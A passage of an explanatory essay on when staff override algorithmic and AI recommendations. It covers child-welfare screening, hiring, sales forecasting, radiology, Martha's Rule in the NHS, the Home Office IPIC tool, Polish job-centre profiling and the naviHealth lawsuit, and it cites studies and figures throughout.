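The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, later reanalysed the episode with regression models in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. They warn that the fault did not affect calls at random. When a call's score was too low, the odds that workers would investigate it were about 1.7 times as high as for a call with the same correct score and no error. If workers had only corrected for the fault, the two rates should have been equal. The most likely explanation is that the affected calls were riskier than even the corrected score indicated,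 so some of the workers' apparent skill at detecting errors may have been a response to alarming calls. The evidence on false flags is thin, with only 41 cases, but it hints that the flag did push workers into unnecessary investigations. Most of the scoring errors were also mild, and nobody knows what happened to the children in calls that workers screened out.

None of this overturns the main finding that workers did not follow the displayed score blindly. They had heard the call, and they could see in the county's records the history that the tool had read as zero. De-Arteaga and colleagues also wondered whether it helped that many of the workers had learned the job before the tool existed. If so, the skill might disappear as those workers retired.

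In *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cheng and Chouldechova (2022) studied 76 workers: 11 seniors who had done the job before the tool arrived, 16 juniors who started afterwards and 49 temporary staff. For calls with the same displayed score and similar characteristics, workers were about 12 percentage points more likely to order an investigation if the score was too low than if it was correct. Among calls without the mandatory flag, the difference was 14 percentage points for seniors, 15 for juniors and 14 for temporary staff. Juniors followed the score slightly more closely in general. Each extra point on the scale raised their chance of ordering an investigation by 1.1 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for seniors.

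The newer workers showed no sign of being worse at compensating for low scores, although they may have picked up habits from the senior workers around them. Cheng and Chouldechova measured what workers decided and had no good data on whether the decisions were right.

The workers' greater success with scores that were too low may be specific to their job. A caller describing an injured or hungry child gives a worker a reason to go above the score, while evidence that a family is fine is harder to get over the telephone. Fogliato and colleagues cite an older study by Bushway and colleagues of Maryland courts, where people had miscalculated some of the recommended sentences. Judges tended to discount mistakenly harsh recommendations and, for violent offences, to follow mistakenly lenient ones.

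### Hiring managers and sales forecasters

Companies have a longer record of letting staff overrule statistical tools. *Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2015) examined 15 firms that introduced a job test for low-skilled service work. According to Carrier Management (2015), a trade publication, the data covered more than 300,000 hires for jobs such as data entry and call-centre work. Applicants answered questions about their technical skills, personality, cognitive ability and fit for the job, and an algorithm used the answers to rate them by colour, with green for the most promising. Managers could hire whomever they liked.

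An early abstract of *Discretion in Hiring* reports that testing lengthened the time new workers stayed by about 15 percent. Among managers who faced similar pools of applicants, those who overruled the test more often ended up with worse hires. As with bail, nobody observes how the rejected applicants would have done, so the study compares managers rather than individual decisions. Managers who often overruled the test may still have made some good exceptions. Hoffman and colleagues write that managers often overrule the test because they are biased or mistaken, and "not only because they have superior private information".

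Researchers can score both the original sales forecast and the altered one, because actual sales become known whichever forecast is used. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) covers more than 60,000 forecasts at four British-based companies. Staff altered 75 percent of the statistical forecasts on average, and 91 percent at a food manufacturer. At the companies other than the one retailer, the changes reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones made little difference and sometimes reduced it.

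Fildes and Goodwin suggest that people tend to make large changes only when they have solid information about a coming event, because senior managers will notice if a large change goes wrong. Many of the small changes looked like tinkering by people who wanted to show they were doing their job. Downward changes were much more useful than upward ones. Outside the retailer, more than a third of upward changes were in the wrong direction, probably because of optimism about promotions and price cuts. If those companies had allowed only downward changes, the improvement would have been over 20 points.

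When the retailer's staff raised the model's forecasts, the average error rose from 32 to 65 percent. But the staff were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, and calling that a forecast. Fildes and Goodwin still partly fault the staff, who had never defined the term or worked out what risk of running short was acceptable. Anyone counting wrong overrides should first check that the staff and the model are estimating the same quantity.

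Newer work gives little reason to think that forecasters have improved. Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets (2025), in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies. Forecasters' changes typically improved accuracy and reduced bias for just over half of the products. As before, upward changes were more likely to make forecasts worse, and large downward changes were the most useful. The researchers found only weak evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the algorithm lacked. More often, forecasters seemed to respond to cues that were irrelevant or had little predictive value.

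A field experiment at an American car-parts chain, summarised in *Management Science*'s *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, had a better result. Kesavan and colleagues (2025) let staff adjust the forecasts that fed into an inventory algorithm, and profits rose by 4.92 percent on average. The gains were largest for high-margin products, products with little sales history and products from large suppliers. After an earlier experiment in the automotive industry, Kesavan and Kushwaha had urged companies to rethink managers' power to override such tools. The newer result may be better partly because staff changed the algorithm's inputs rather than its output, so the algorithm still did the rest of the calculation.

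### New facts and second thoughts

Several of these results are consistent with the idea that overrides help when staff have information the model lacks, and hurt when staff reweigh information it has already used. Car-parts staff added the most value where the sales history was short, and forecasters did best when their changes were big enough to need a real reason. The better bail judges used the algorithm's inputs no better than their colleagues did, and their advantage came from elsewhere.

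Experiments by Balakrishnan and colleagues, which the *Management Science* editors also summarise, suggest why people find the rule hard to follow. Participants who predicted demand tended to average their own estimate with the algorithm's, using much the same weights every time. Suppose a shop manager always orders the midpoint between the two estimates, and the algorithm forecasts sales of 500. She knows that the rival store next door has just closed, so she expects 700 and orders 600, which is too few. The next week the forecast is again 500. She has no extra information but feels that sales will be 400, so she orders 450 when she should have ordered 500. Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used reduced the problem, because they could better judge whether they knew anything it had missed.

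But the rule doesn't explain most of the harm in the bail study. The weaker judges raised misconduct by 3.5 points relative to the algorithm. The predictable ways they used the algorithm's own inputs explain only about 0.7 of those points, and including the other facts on the report raises that to about 1.0. The estimates are imprecise, but most of the harm seems to come from inconsistency, or from things the judges knew or felt that the researchers couldn't see. A missing telephone number and Hart's dialysis catheter can both be private information in this sense, but only the catheter mattered much to the decision.

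The Allegheny workers are a different kind of exception. Much of the information they used was not private, since the tool was supposed to have the same records. They helped because the tool's copy was wrong. Checking whether an input is correct is different from deciding that a correct input deserves more weight, and a rule requiring staff to leave the model's inputs alone would have prevented that checking. In another experiment in the *Management Science* issue, Wang and colleagues (2025) had people and algorithms evaluate loan applications together. The human evaluators added the most value when they overrode the algorithm because they noticed inconsistencies in its recommendations. Noticing these need not require outside information either.

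Angelova and colleagues review comparable evidence on written guidelines in medicine. Abaluck and colleagues found that measurable differences between patients did not justify most departures from guidelines for atrial fibrillation, a heart-rhythm disorder. Yet Finkelstein and colleagues found that doctors and their close relatives follow guidelines on medication less often than other patients do, perhaps because they know more. If so, some departures reflect expertise, and it would be wrong to count every departure as an error.

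Under a better version of the rule, staff would give a specific reason, such as a relevant missing fact, a wrong entry or a contradiction in the output, and the institution would check whether reasons of that kind tend to be right. Checking this requires records. In Fildes and Goodwin's survey of forecasters, 69 percent of companies claimed to record why staff changed a forecast, but none of the four companies the researchers observed did so effectively.

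## What starts a dispute

The bail judges, call workers and forecasters all decided for themselves when to depart from a recommendation. An institution that relies on staff to do this never re-examines the cases in which they followed the model. But a review can also start without an objection. Software can detect that a judgement someone recorded independently differs from the AI's, a rule can send certain cases to a second reviewer whatever anyone thinks of them, or the institution can pick cases at random.

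In the earlier example of 8,000 routine and 2,000 hard cases, staff disagree with the model on 430 of its 500 errors and make the same mistake on the other 70.

| What starts a review | Cases reviewed | Model errors reached, staff disagree (of 430) | Model errors reached, staff agree (of 70) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff object to 40% of disagreements, at random | 544 | 172 | 0 |
| Software reports every disagreement | 1,360 | 430 | 0 |
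| A rule sends every hard case | 2,000 | 357 | 63 |
| A random 2% sample | 200 | about 9 | 1 or 2 |

The reviewer may still get some of these cases wrong. But if the institution waits for a disagreement, the 70 shared errors never reach a reviewer, however outspoken the staff are. There could be many more than 70 if staff and model errors are as closely correlated as those Shi and colleagues measured.

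### Waiting for someone to object

An objection can catch errors that no rule anticipated, because it can rest on something only the objector has seen, like Hart's catheter. But whether anyone objects depends on who is working. Goldsmith-Pinkham (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced software that flags pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Some radiologists rejected half of the software's flags, while others accepted nearly all. Overall, they rejected 30 percent of flags at first and 12 percent by the second year.

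Disputes per flag fell by more than half. The radiologists may have learned, correctly, that the flags were usually right. They may also have been checking less, since the number of scans each of them read per month nearly doubled. Patient mortality did not change, which is reassuring, but mortality is only a rough measure of how well people read scans. A hospital that reviewed only objections would have seen the drop without knowing which explanation was right.

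AI advice can remove doubts that might otherwise have started a dispute. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that people with access to AI advice are less willing to admit that they don't know, even when the advice is wrong and they have an incentive to be accurate. Using the advice was reasonable, since it raised accuracy by 6 to 7 points in one of the experiments. But a benefits officer who would have written "not sure" without the AI now has an answer and no reason to ask a colleague.

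### Experiments on automation bias

The best-known evidence that a wrong suggestion can mislead experts comes from breast imaging. Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for reporting breast images. Each image came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed came from a new AI system, though the researchers had only simulated one. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, gives the share of mammograms that readers rated correctly:

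| Readers | Suggestion right | Suggestion wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every image came with a suggestion, so the study doesn't show how many of those 12 mammograms the radiologists would have misread without one. A hospital would also probably not keep software that was wrong three times in ten. Still, the result weighs against a procedure that relies on objections, because inexperienced readers gave a wrong rating themselves in about four out of five cases where they needed to object.

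Experience gave better protection in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine readers assessed brain scans with and without AI markings. When the AI had marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers judged the scan unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both times. With 30 readings per group, one or two unusual readers could account for much of the difference between the groups.

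### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

If a staff member records her judgement before seeing the AI's recommendation, software can compare the two and open a review if they differ. Nobody has to notice the disagreement or tell a supervisor that the AI is wrong. Medical ethicists have proposed a "rule of disagreement" along these lines for doctors who use AI.

The comparison needs two independent judgements, which many ways of using AI don't provide. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* lists three ways to use AI in mammography: it can replace one of two human readers, sort images by how likely they are to show cancer, or advise the radiologist during reading. Only the first automatically produces a separate human reading to compare with the AI's. In cancer pathology, *Smart Lies and Sharp Eyes* recommends getting a separate reading by having the pathologist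 read the slide before any AI markings appear.

The institution also has to record the answer a person gives before seeing the AI's, because people often change it afterward. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, participants interpreted X-ray examinations before and after receiving AI feedback. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong (9.6 points among students). In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), doctors who had first made their own diagnosis converged strongly on the AI's diagnosis once they saw its evidence. A hospital that stored only their final diagnoses would have had few disagreements to review.

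Whether judging a case before seeing the AI's recommendation improves a person's final decision seems to depend on how good the AI is. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice*, a randomised experiment with trainee teachers, found a benefit mainly when the AI's recommendation was wrong. In those cases, trainees who had committed to a judgment first were more accurate and less likely to copy the recommendation.

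A randomised trial with doctors found no overall benefit from making a judgment before seeing the AI's. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 doctors written cases based on real patients and a customised version of GPT-4. One group could consult the AI from the start. The other answered first using conventional resources, then saw the AI's analysis and could revise. The group that judged first scored 75 percent before seeing the AI and 82 percent afterwards, while the group that began with the AI scored 85 percent. The three-point difference between the groups was not statistically significant. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that began with the AI did significantly better, by 8.9 percent.

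These results are compatible. The AI alone scored higher than the doctors did without it, and the trial included no deliberately wrong advice, so being drawn towards the AI's answer usually helped the doctors. After seeing the AI's answer, the doctors who had judged first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. Nobody else reviewed the disagreements, so we don't know from this trial how many of those 12 a reviewer would have corrected.

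Doctors who judged first took an average of 688 seconds per case, compared with 631 for the other group. The 57-second difference was not significant either, but it grew to 92 seconds and became significant when Everett and colleagues left out six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions. Over 10,000 cases, 57 seconds each would add up to about 158 hours of doctors' time. For something simpler, such as a sepsis alert, a nurse might only need to record "yes", "no" or "not sure" before opening it.

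A hospital without time to review every disagreement could start with cases where someone was confident in their own answer but switched to the AI's. In a small study, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants whose first answer differed from the AI's switched to the AI's answer 36 percent of the time when their confidence was highest, and 82 percent of the time when it was lowest. Asking why people switched would also help. Radiology residents in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* sometimes changed a rating because the AI had pointed out something they had missed, and sometimes because they trusted it more than themselves. The second reason is more worrying because a resident can defer to the AI without looking at the image again.

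The AI also must not see the person's answer before it gives its own. Everett and colleagues told their AI to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's view, but it evidently didn't. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's analysis included all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48 percent of the time when the AI had seen them, and 3 percent of the time when it had not.

In *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*, Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) tested 21 configurations of eight models on 61 published cases. When the models first saw a clinician's reasoning that omitted the correct diagnosis, they became less likely to include it, by 5.4 points on average and nearly 30 points for GPT-4o. The most resistant models barely changed. If a hospital pastes the nurse's note into the prompt, the AI may copy her mistake and the software may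 then report that the two agree.

### Rules that send cases to a second reviewer

Many pathology laboratories require a second pathologist to review certain diagnoses even if the first has no doubts. For example, guidelines call for a second pathologist to confirm dysplasia, a precancerous change, in patients with Barrett's oesophagus. A rule like this can catch an error that a pathologist and an AI both made, because the second review happens even when they agree.

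A rule for starting a review can catch errors only in the cases it selects. A rule triggered by a diagnosis of dysplasia can catch false alarms, but not dysplasia that the first pathologist and the AI both reported as normal. A welfare office that reviews every fraud flag before stopping a payment protects claimants from false flags but doesn't look for fraud its model missed. A rule that sends cases to review when the model reports low confidence misses the model's confident errors. Institutions can avoid some of these gaps by selecting cases based on how much harm an error would do, or on features the model handles badly, and by including some cases in which the model found no problem.

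Medical referrals give some idea of how often a second look changes a diagnosis. *Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (Van Such et al., 2017) compared the diagnoses of 286 patients before and after primary-care clinicians referred them to the Mayo Clinic. The final diagnosis was essentially the same for 12 percent, more precise for 66 percent and distinctly different for 21 percent, though some of the changed diagnoses may have been wrong. Clinicians tend to refer patients who puzzle them, so a rule that sent routine cases for review would change far fewer diagnoses. The specialists could also examine the patient again and order tests, which an officer rereading a benefits file cannot do.

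How cases are selected can affect the reviewer's judgement too. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening* warns that if an AI sorts mammograms by risk, radiologists who read the high-risk pile may unconsciously change how readily they call something abnormal. A reviewer who knows that somebody found every case in her queue suspicious might do the same.

### Random samples

Random review protects few patients. In the example, a 2 percent sample includes about 10 of the model's 500 errors, and the other 490 go uncaught unless another check finds them. But because every case has the same chance of selection, reviewers can use the sample to estimate how often the model is wrong across the whole workload. They can't make that estimate from disputed cases alone.

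Small samples give rough estimates. If reviewers find 10 errors in 200 cases, the true error rate could plausibly be from about 2 to 9 percent. Errors that staff and the model both make are even harder to measure. In the example, staff and the model agree on 8,640 cases and are both wrong in 70 of them, or 0.8 percent. A random sample of 200 cases where they agree would contain no errors about one time in five, and a manager might conclude that it was safe to rely on agreement. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 16 errors.

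An institution can get more from the same number of reviews by sampling more heavily where a mistake would do more harm, as long as it adjusts for this when estimating the overall error rate. The reviewer still has to be right, which is one reason to use seeded cases as well.

### When worry is enough

Hospitals already have a procedure for disagreeing with a score. On many wards, nurses record measurements such as heart rate and temperature, which are combined into an early-warning score. If the score is high enough, the nurse calls for help. Many hospitals also include worry among their criteria for calling a rapid-response team, so a nurse who is worried about a patient can call whatever the score is, without having to show that the score is wrong.

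Martha's Rule, which the National Health Service (NHS) in England began introducing in May 2024, extends this to concerns that the patient's own team has not acted on. NHS England's *Martha's Rule* explains that Martha Mills, 13, died in 2021 after developing sepsis in hospital. Staff did not respond to her family's concerns that she was getting worse, and a coroner ruled that she would probably have survived if the hospital had moved her to intensive care earlier.

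Martha's Rule has three parts. Staff ask patients at least once a day how they feel and whether they are getting better or worse. Any staff member who thinks a patient is deteriorating and that colleagues are not responding can ask a different team for a rapid review. Patients, families and carers can do the same by calling a dedicated number. NHS England's *Martha's Rule: core standards* require the reviewing clinician to be someone who is not directly responsible for the patient's ongoing care. The hospital must also tell whoever raised the concern the outcome.

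NHS England's *Martha’s Rule Programme March 2026* (2026) counts 13,481 calls from September 2024 to March 2026:

| Caller | Calls | Related to acute deterioration | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family or carer | 9,682 | 2,814 | 29% |
| Patient | 1,862 | 369 | 20% |
| Staff | 1,937 | 1,153 | 60% |
| All | 13,481 | 4,336 | 32% |

Staff were therefore about twice as likely as callers in general to identify acute deterioration. The other calls could still be useful, since 3,340 of them raised other clinical concerns, such as delayed tests or problems with medication. Of the 4,336 calls about acute deterioration, 574 led to a transfer, for example to intensive care or a specialist ward, and 1,930 led to another change in treatment. In the remaining 1,832, the reviewers gave advice but did not change the patient's care.

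The comparison with the early-warning score is the closest thing here to a dispute with an algorithm. From June 2025 to March 2026, hospitals had recorded a score before 2,255 of the calls about acute deterioration. In 1,816 of these calls (81 percent), the score would not have triggered a review, but 69 percent of those still led to a transfer or a change in treatment. These figures cover all callers, and they don't measure how often the score gave a correct warning that nobody needed to call about. A change in treatment also doesn't prove that the patient needed it. The National Institute for Health and Care Research (NIHR) is funding *National Martha’s Rule Summative Evaluation*, which will examine the rule's effects on deaths and intensive-care admissions.

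Staff seldom use Martha's Rule. They made 156 calls in March 2026, when 216 hospital sites reported data, an average of fewer than one per site. Perhaps most concerns are answered through ordinary channels, or perhaps nurses hesitate to go over a consultant's head. Martha's parents favour the second kind of explanation. In NHS England's *1,000 NHS staff call Martha’s Rule helplines in first 18 months*, they blamed hierarchy, poor communication and "some doctors' resistance to being challenged".

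The daily question differs in that staff ask it whether or not anyone has complained. Of the 1,854 acute-deterioration calls for which staff had asked it, 448 were made because of the answer. An institution using AI could likewise routinely ask staff whether anything about a case worries them, including when they have accepted the recommendation.

The NHS is still expanding Martha's Rule. Its contract requires hospital trusts to have all three parts in place by the end of March 2027, and Healthcare Today's *Martha’s Rule to be rolled out to all A&Es* (2026) reports that emergency departments will follow by March 2028. A pilot in seven trusts' emergency departments received 69 calls in about six months and needed no extra clinical staff. By July 2026 the national total had passed 19,000 calls.

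Martha's Rule concerns decisions by people, but much of it would suit disputes about AI. The person who objects needs a concern, not proof, and doesn't need permission from the colleague she is challenging. Another team then reviews the patient. For an AI recommendation, that team would also have to be independent of the model, because a second doctor who simply reads the same alert doesn't give the nurse much of a second opinion.

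Some parts of the rule won't carry over so easily. A review team can examine a deteriorating patient within the hour, while a benefits officer's worry about a fraud flag may take weeks to resolve. The rule is also meant for people who fear that a patient is getting worse and that nobody is doing enough. Hart feared that the hospital was about to do too much, so a version for AI would have to let him call for a review before the fluids were given.

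## What it costs to say no: forms, defaults, sign-off and targets

Under Martha's Rule, a worried nurse can get a review with one telephone call. Staff who doubt an AI recommendation often have to do more, such as write an explanation, find a supervisor or fall behind on the day's cases, whereas accepting it may take one click. The extra work and delay are small compared with what the patient or claimant could lose, but they fall on the staff member, who isn't the one harmed by the error.

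### The Home Office's IPIC tool

The UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to pick out cases for its immigration enforcement staff. The tool applies rules to a large pool of records and returns a prioritised list, with a suggested next action for each case. An official accepts the recommendation if it is appropriate and rejects it if not. The Home Office says IPIC is not trained on data, but the official would face the same choice with a trained model.

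Privacy International, a London campaign group, obtained some of the training material after a year of freedom-of-information requests. According to the group's *Automating the hostile environment*, officials have to explain rejecting a recommendation but not accepting one, and they have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The group asks what would stop officials with demanding targets and a backlog of cases from accepting recommendations because it is less work.

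The explanation makes rejecting slower, but the effect of the longer window is less clear. Officials have more time to change a rejection to an acceptance than the reverse, which Privacy International regards as another push towards accepting. But an unsure official might reject because she has longer to change that decision. The difference may also have a practical reason, if other staff start work on a case soon after an official accepts the recommendation. Even so, officials need to be able to reverse an acceptance at least as much as a rejection, because a mistaken acceptance can lead to enforcement action against someone.

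In November 2024, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, settled a dispute over the release of IPIC documents. According to the ICO's *Freedom of Information Act 2000 (FOIA) Decision notice* (2024), the Home Office said that staff make the decisions, that it encourages them to reject unsuitable recommendations, and that it sets no targets for accepting or rejecting. Accepting a recommendation does not start the action, because an official still has to enter it in the main casework system. The Home Office also said that IPIC recommends which cases to work on, not whether to grant someone's application or bail.

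The Commissioner accepted this account, but he was ruling on whether the Home Office could withhold information, and did not test how officials use the tool. Both sides' descriptions may well be accurate, because a department can encourage staff to reject bad recommendations and still make rejecting slower. The second step after an acceptance is a much better safeguard if the official reconsiders at that point than if she just copies the action across. The Home Office checks a random sample of data from its rules each year, which may reveal a faulty rule but won't necessarily reveal officials who accept too readily. Neither side gives the share of recommendations that officials reject.

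On 18 August 2025, Privacy International complained to the ICO about IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. Its *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK Government* says that reviewers can only accept or reject the second tool's recommendation, which is typically to continue the tag or switch the person to a tracking device that isn't fitted to the body. The Home Office used this tool in more than 1,700 reviews over 80 days in 2023, according to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*.

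Privacy International wants the ICO to order the Home Office to stop processing data with both tools. It argues, among other things, that human review is so limited that some decisions may in effect be solely automated, which would bring them under the UK version of Article 22. Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating. Privacy International's case page, *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, records no outcome.

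### How a short form changes decisions

A simple calculation shows how much an explanation box could matter. Suppose an official would give up 20 minutes of her own time to get a case right. She thinks the recommendation is wrong with probability p, and rejecting it takes c minutes longer than accepting it. Rejecting is then worth 20p − c to her and accepting is worth 20(1−p), so she rejects only if

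p > 1/2 + c/40.

Without a form, she rejects a recommendation whenever she thinks it is more likely wrong than right. With a four-minute form, she rejects it only if she is more than 60 percent sure it is wrong, and with a ten-minute form, only if she is more than 75 percent sure. With a 20-minute form, she never rejects a recommendation.

In this example, she doubts 100 recommendations. She puts the chance of error at 55 percent for 40 of them, 70 percent for another 40 and 90 percent for the other 20. The errors in this table are the wrong recommendations she accepts plus the right ones she rejects.

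| Extra time to reject | Rejections | Errors if her estimates are accurate | Errors if the true chance is 25 points lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 32 | 57 |
| 4 minutes | 60 | 36 | 41 |
| 10 minutes | 20 | 52 | 37 |
| 20 minutes | 0 | 68 | 43 |

If she judges her doubts well, the form only does harm, though a short one does little harm. If she is overconfident, the ten-minute form prevents 20 errors by making her drop her weaker objections. An institution might therefore want a fairly demanding form if its staff resemble the weaker bail judges, and hardly any form if they resemble the Allegheny call workers.

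But the form also deters staff who care less or are more tired. An official who would give up only five minutes to get a case right has to be more than 90 percent sure the recommendation is wrong before she fills in the four-minute form. So two officials with the same doubt about the same claimant can make opposite decisions.

### Polish job centres and hidden overrides

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used software to sort unemployed people into three profiles that determined what help they could get. People in profile II could apply for the widest range, including training and subsidised work. Those in profile III did not have to look for a job, but they could not use the regular programmes. The software took eight answers from existing records, and the clerk entered 16 more during an interview. A hidden formula converted the answers into a score and recommended a profile. The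 clerk could choose a different profile, but had to justify the choice.

Clerks changed fewer than 4 percent of the profiles. In *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found that clerks were reluctant to correct the algorithm even though they were critical of it, so the low rate is not good evidence that they nearly always agreed with it. They use interviews, documents and statistics to examine how an ambiguous policy, electronic surveillance, local management and working conditions influenced that reluctance, and how clerks differed in the way they saw their responsibility for the decision.

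*Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that Polish policy-makers also presented the tool's results as "objective", in contrast with the "subjective" assessments of frontline staff. A clerk who overrode the tool was therefore using the kind of judgement it was meant to replace. An article from HIIG, a Berlin institute for internet research, reports that many clerks treated the computer's decision as final. Others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, or adjusted it to what the unemployed person expected.

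Some clerks influenced the result by changing the data they entered. Suppose a clerk thinks a man belongs in profile II, but the software puts him in profile III. She can override the recommendation and write a justification, or she can change one of the answers and accept the new result. This may not feel like cheating if, for example, the question asked for the main reason he had registered and allowed only one answer, as one question did, though many people would have had several reasons.

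A disagreement settled this way appears in the statistics as an acceptance. The ministry could not have known from a 4 percent override rate how often clerks disagreed, and the altered answers also made its data on unemployed people less accurate. Making overrides laborious may reduce the number recorded without making staff agree with the system much more often.

It was also hard for clerks to justify an override. The ministry had adjusted the formula so that about 60 percent of people would fall into profile II and 20 percent into each of the others. It later changed the split to 70 percent and 15 percent, which it estimated would affect the profiles of more than 10 percent of unemployed people. A person's profile could therefore change even though nothing about her had. A clerk could explain why someone needed training but couldn't show where a hidden formula had gone wrong, especially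 when officials had chosen its cut-offs partly for economic reasons. Poland withdrew the system after its Constitutional Tribunal ruled against it on data-protection grounds.

### Sign-off by supervisors and quality staff

Some Dutch municipalities use software called Avola, which applies the rules of benefits law to an applicant's details and advises the caseworker on whether the person qualifies. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied its use in a city they do not name. A participant from a civil-society organisation pointed out that the city's public description could not show the conditions under which caseworkers decide. Caseworkers may be short of time, and if they depart from the advice they have to write a report, which quality-assurance staff check. This was a remark in a workshop, and the study did not measure how often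 caseworkers depart from the advice or whether having to write the report deters them.

Two entries in the Dutch Algorithm Register state that staff may deviate from a system's advice, but neither explains what a caseworker has to do to deviate. Rotterdam's entry, *Rights of Rotterdam residents*, states that a professional always makes the decision and may deviate from the advice. The Leiden region's entry, *Assess assistance application*, has almost the same wording and adds that a staff member always checks the advice.

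Both entries also claim that incorrect information is the only possible cause of wrong advice. Even if that were true, checking only the deviations would be a poor way to look for errors. Under that procedure, a caseworker who notices an out-of-date record and departs from the advice has her work checked, but a colleague who misses the problem and follows the advice to refuse the benefit does not. The city that de Troya and colleagues studied did not track error metrics, and in its own assessment it described errors as "so marginal that no number can be attached to it".

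Call workers in Allegheny County needed a supervisor's agreement to drop a call that the tool had flagged, but they still overrode the tool. The requirement also did not seem to separate good overrides from bad ones very well, though the evidence for this, which comes from calls flagged by mistake, is thin.

How burdensome sign-off is depends on the supervisor. Approval from someone who sits nearby and asks a single question takes a minute and adds a second check, but if the supervisor is hard to find, the rule can work like a ban. Approval may also reassure a worker who fears taking the blame alone. The Allegheny rule requires permission only to do less than the tool recommends, so it protects children more than it protects families from needless investigations.

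### Targets for speed and for agreement

A target for the number of cases can limit how many AI recommendations an official can reject, even if her employer sets no target for rejections. Suppose she has 360 minutes a day for reviews, each case takes five minutes, and rejecting the recommendation takes another four. If she has to finish 65 cases, she has time for at most eight rejections. If her manager raises the target to 70, she has time for at most two, so the largest share she can reject falls from 12 percent to 3 percent.

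naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth, the largest US health insurer, managed care for older patients after they left hospital. It used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how long they would need to stay in a rehabilitation facility. In November 2023 the health news outlet STAT reported that managers had set staff a goal of keeping stays within 3 percent of the algorithm's prediction, and later within 1 percent. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1 percent is less than five hours. If managers applied the goal to an average, an employee who let one patient stay longer would have needed others to leave early.

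Patients and their families sued the same month, alleging that the company disciplined and fired employees who departed from the tool's predictions, regardless of what the patient needed. UnitedHealth said that the suit had no merit and that the company did not use the tool to make coverage decisions. It said the tool was a guide to help tell families and care providers what help a patient might need, and that coverage depended on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan.

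That answer covers who makes the formal decision, but not whether managers judged employees by how closely they followed the prediction. If they did, an employee with full authority to recommend a longer stay could still have risked her job by doing so.

The plaintiffs also allege that the algorithm has an error rate above 90 percent, because patients won more than 90 percent of their appeals against denials. But the plaintiffs say only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appeal. Those who do probably have unusually strong cases, so we can't infer from their reversal rate how often the other denials were wrong.

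In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several claims against UnitedHealth but allowed those for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to proceed. UnitedHealth had stated in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the coverage decisions, so the surviving claims depend partly on whether they did.

### Drug alerts that doctors dismiss with a click

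Hospitals have long used recommendations that are very easy to override. When a doctor orders a drug, the prescribing software may warn her about an allergy, an interaction with another drug or an unsuitable dose. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules, and doctors can dismiss many with one click. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) reviewed earlier studies and found that doctors overrode 49 to 96 percent of alerts.

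Such a high rate doesn't show whether the alerts or the doctors were at fault. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) found that doctors and other prescribers overrode about 77 percent of allergy alerts and 78 percent of alerts about patients' kidney function. Although these rates were nearly the same, when the researchers reviewed a sample of the overrides, they judged 92 percent of those for allergies appropriate, but only 12 percent of those for kidney function.

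Clicking to override an alert also differs from a rejection in IPIC, because the doctor has already chosen a drug when the alert interrupts her, and overriding it lets her go ahead with that choice. After dozens of irrelevant alerts, she may dismiss the next one without reading it. The hospital then has a large number of recorded disagreements, many of which involved no judgement about the patient.

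Making overrides harder can change behaviour a great deal. In *Unintended Effects of a Computerized Physician Order Entry Nearly Hard-Stop Alert*, Strom and colleagues (2010) randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians to the usual procedure or to an alert that almost completely blocked orders combining warfarin, a blood thinner, with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Clinicians dropped the order after 57 percent of the blocking alerts, compared with about 14 percent of cases under the usual procedure. But the researchers stopped the trial early because four patients had delays in getting a drug they needed. For some patients the combination, or one of the two drugs, was the right treatment, and the alert made it hard for their doctors to order it.

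### Who should have to give reasons

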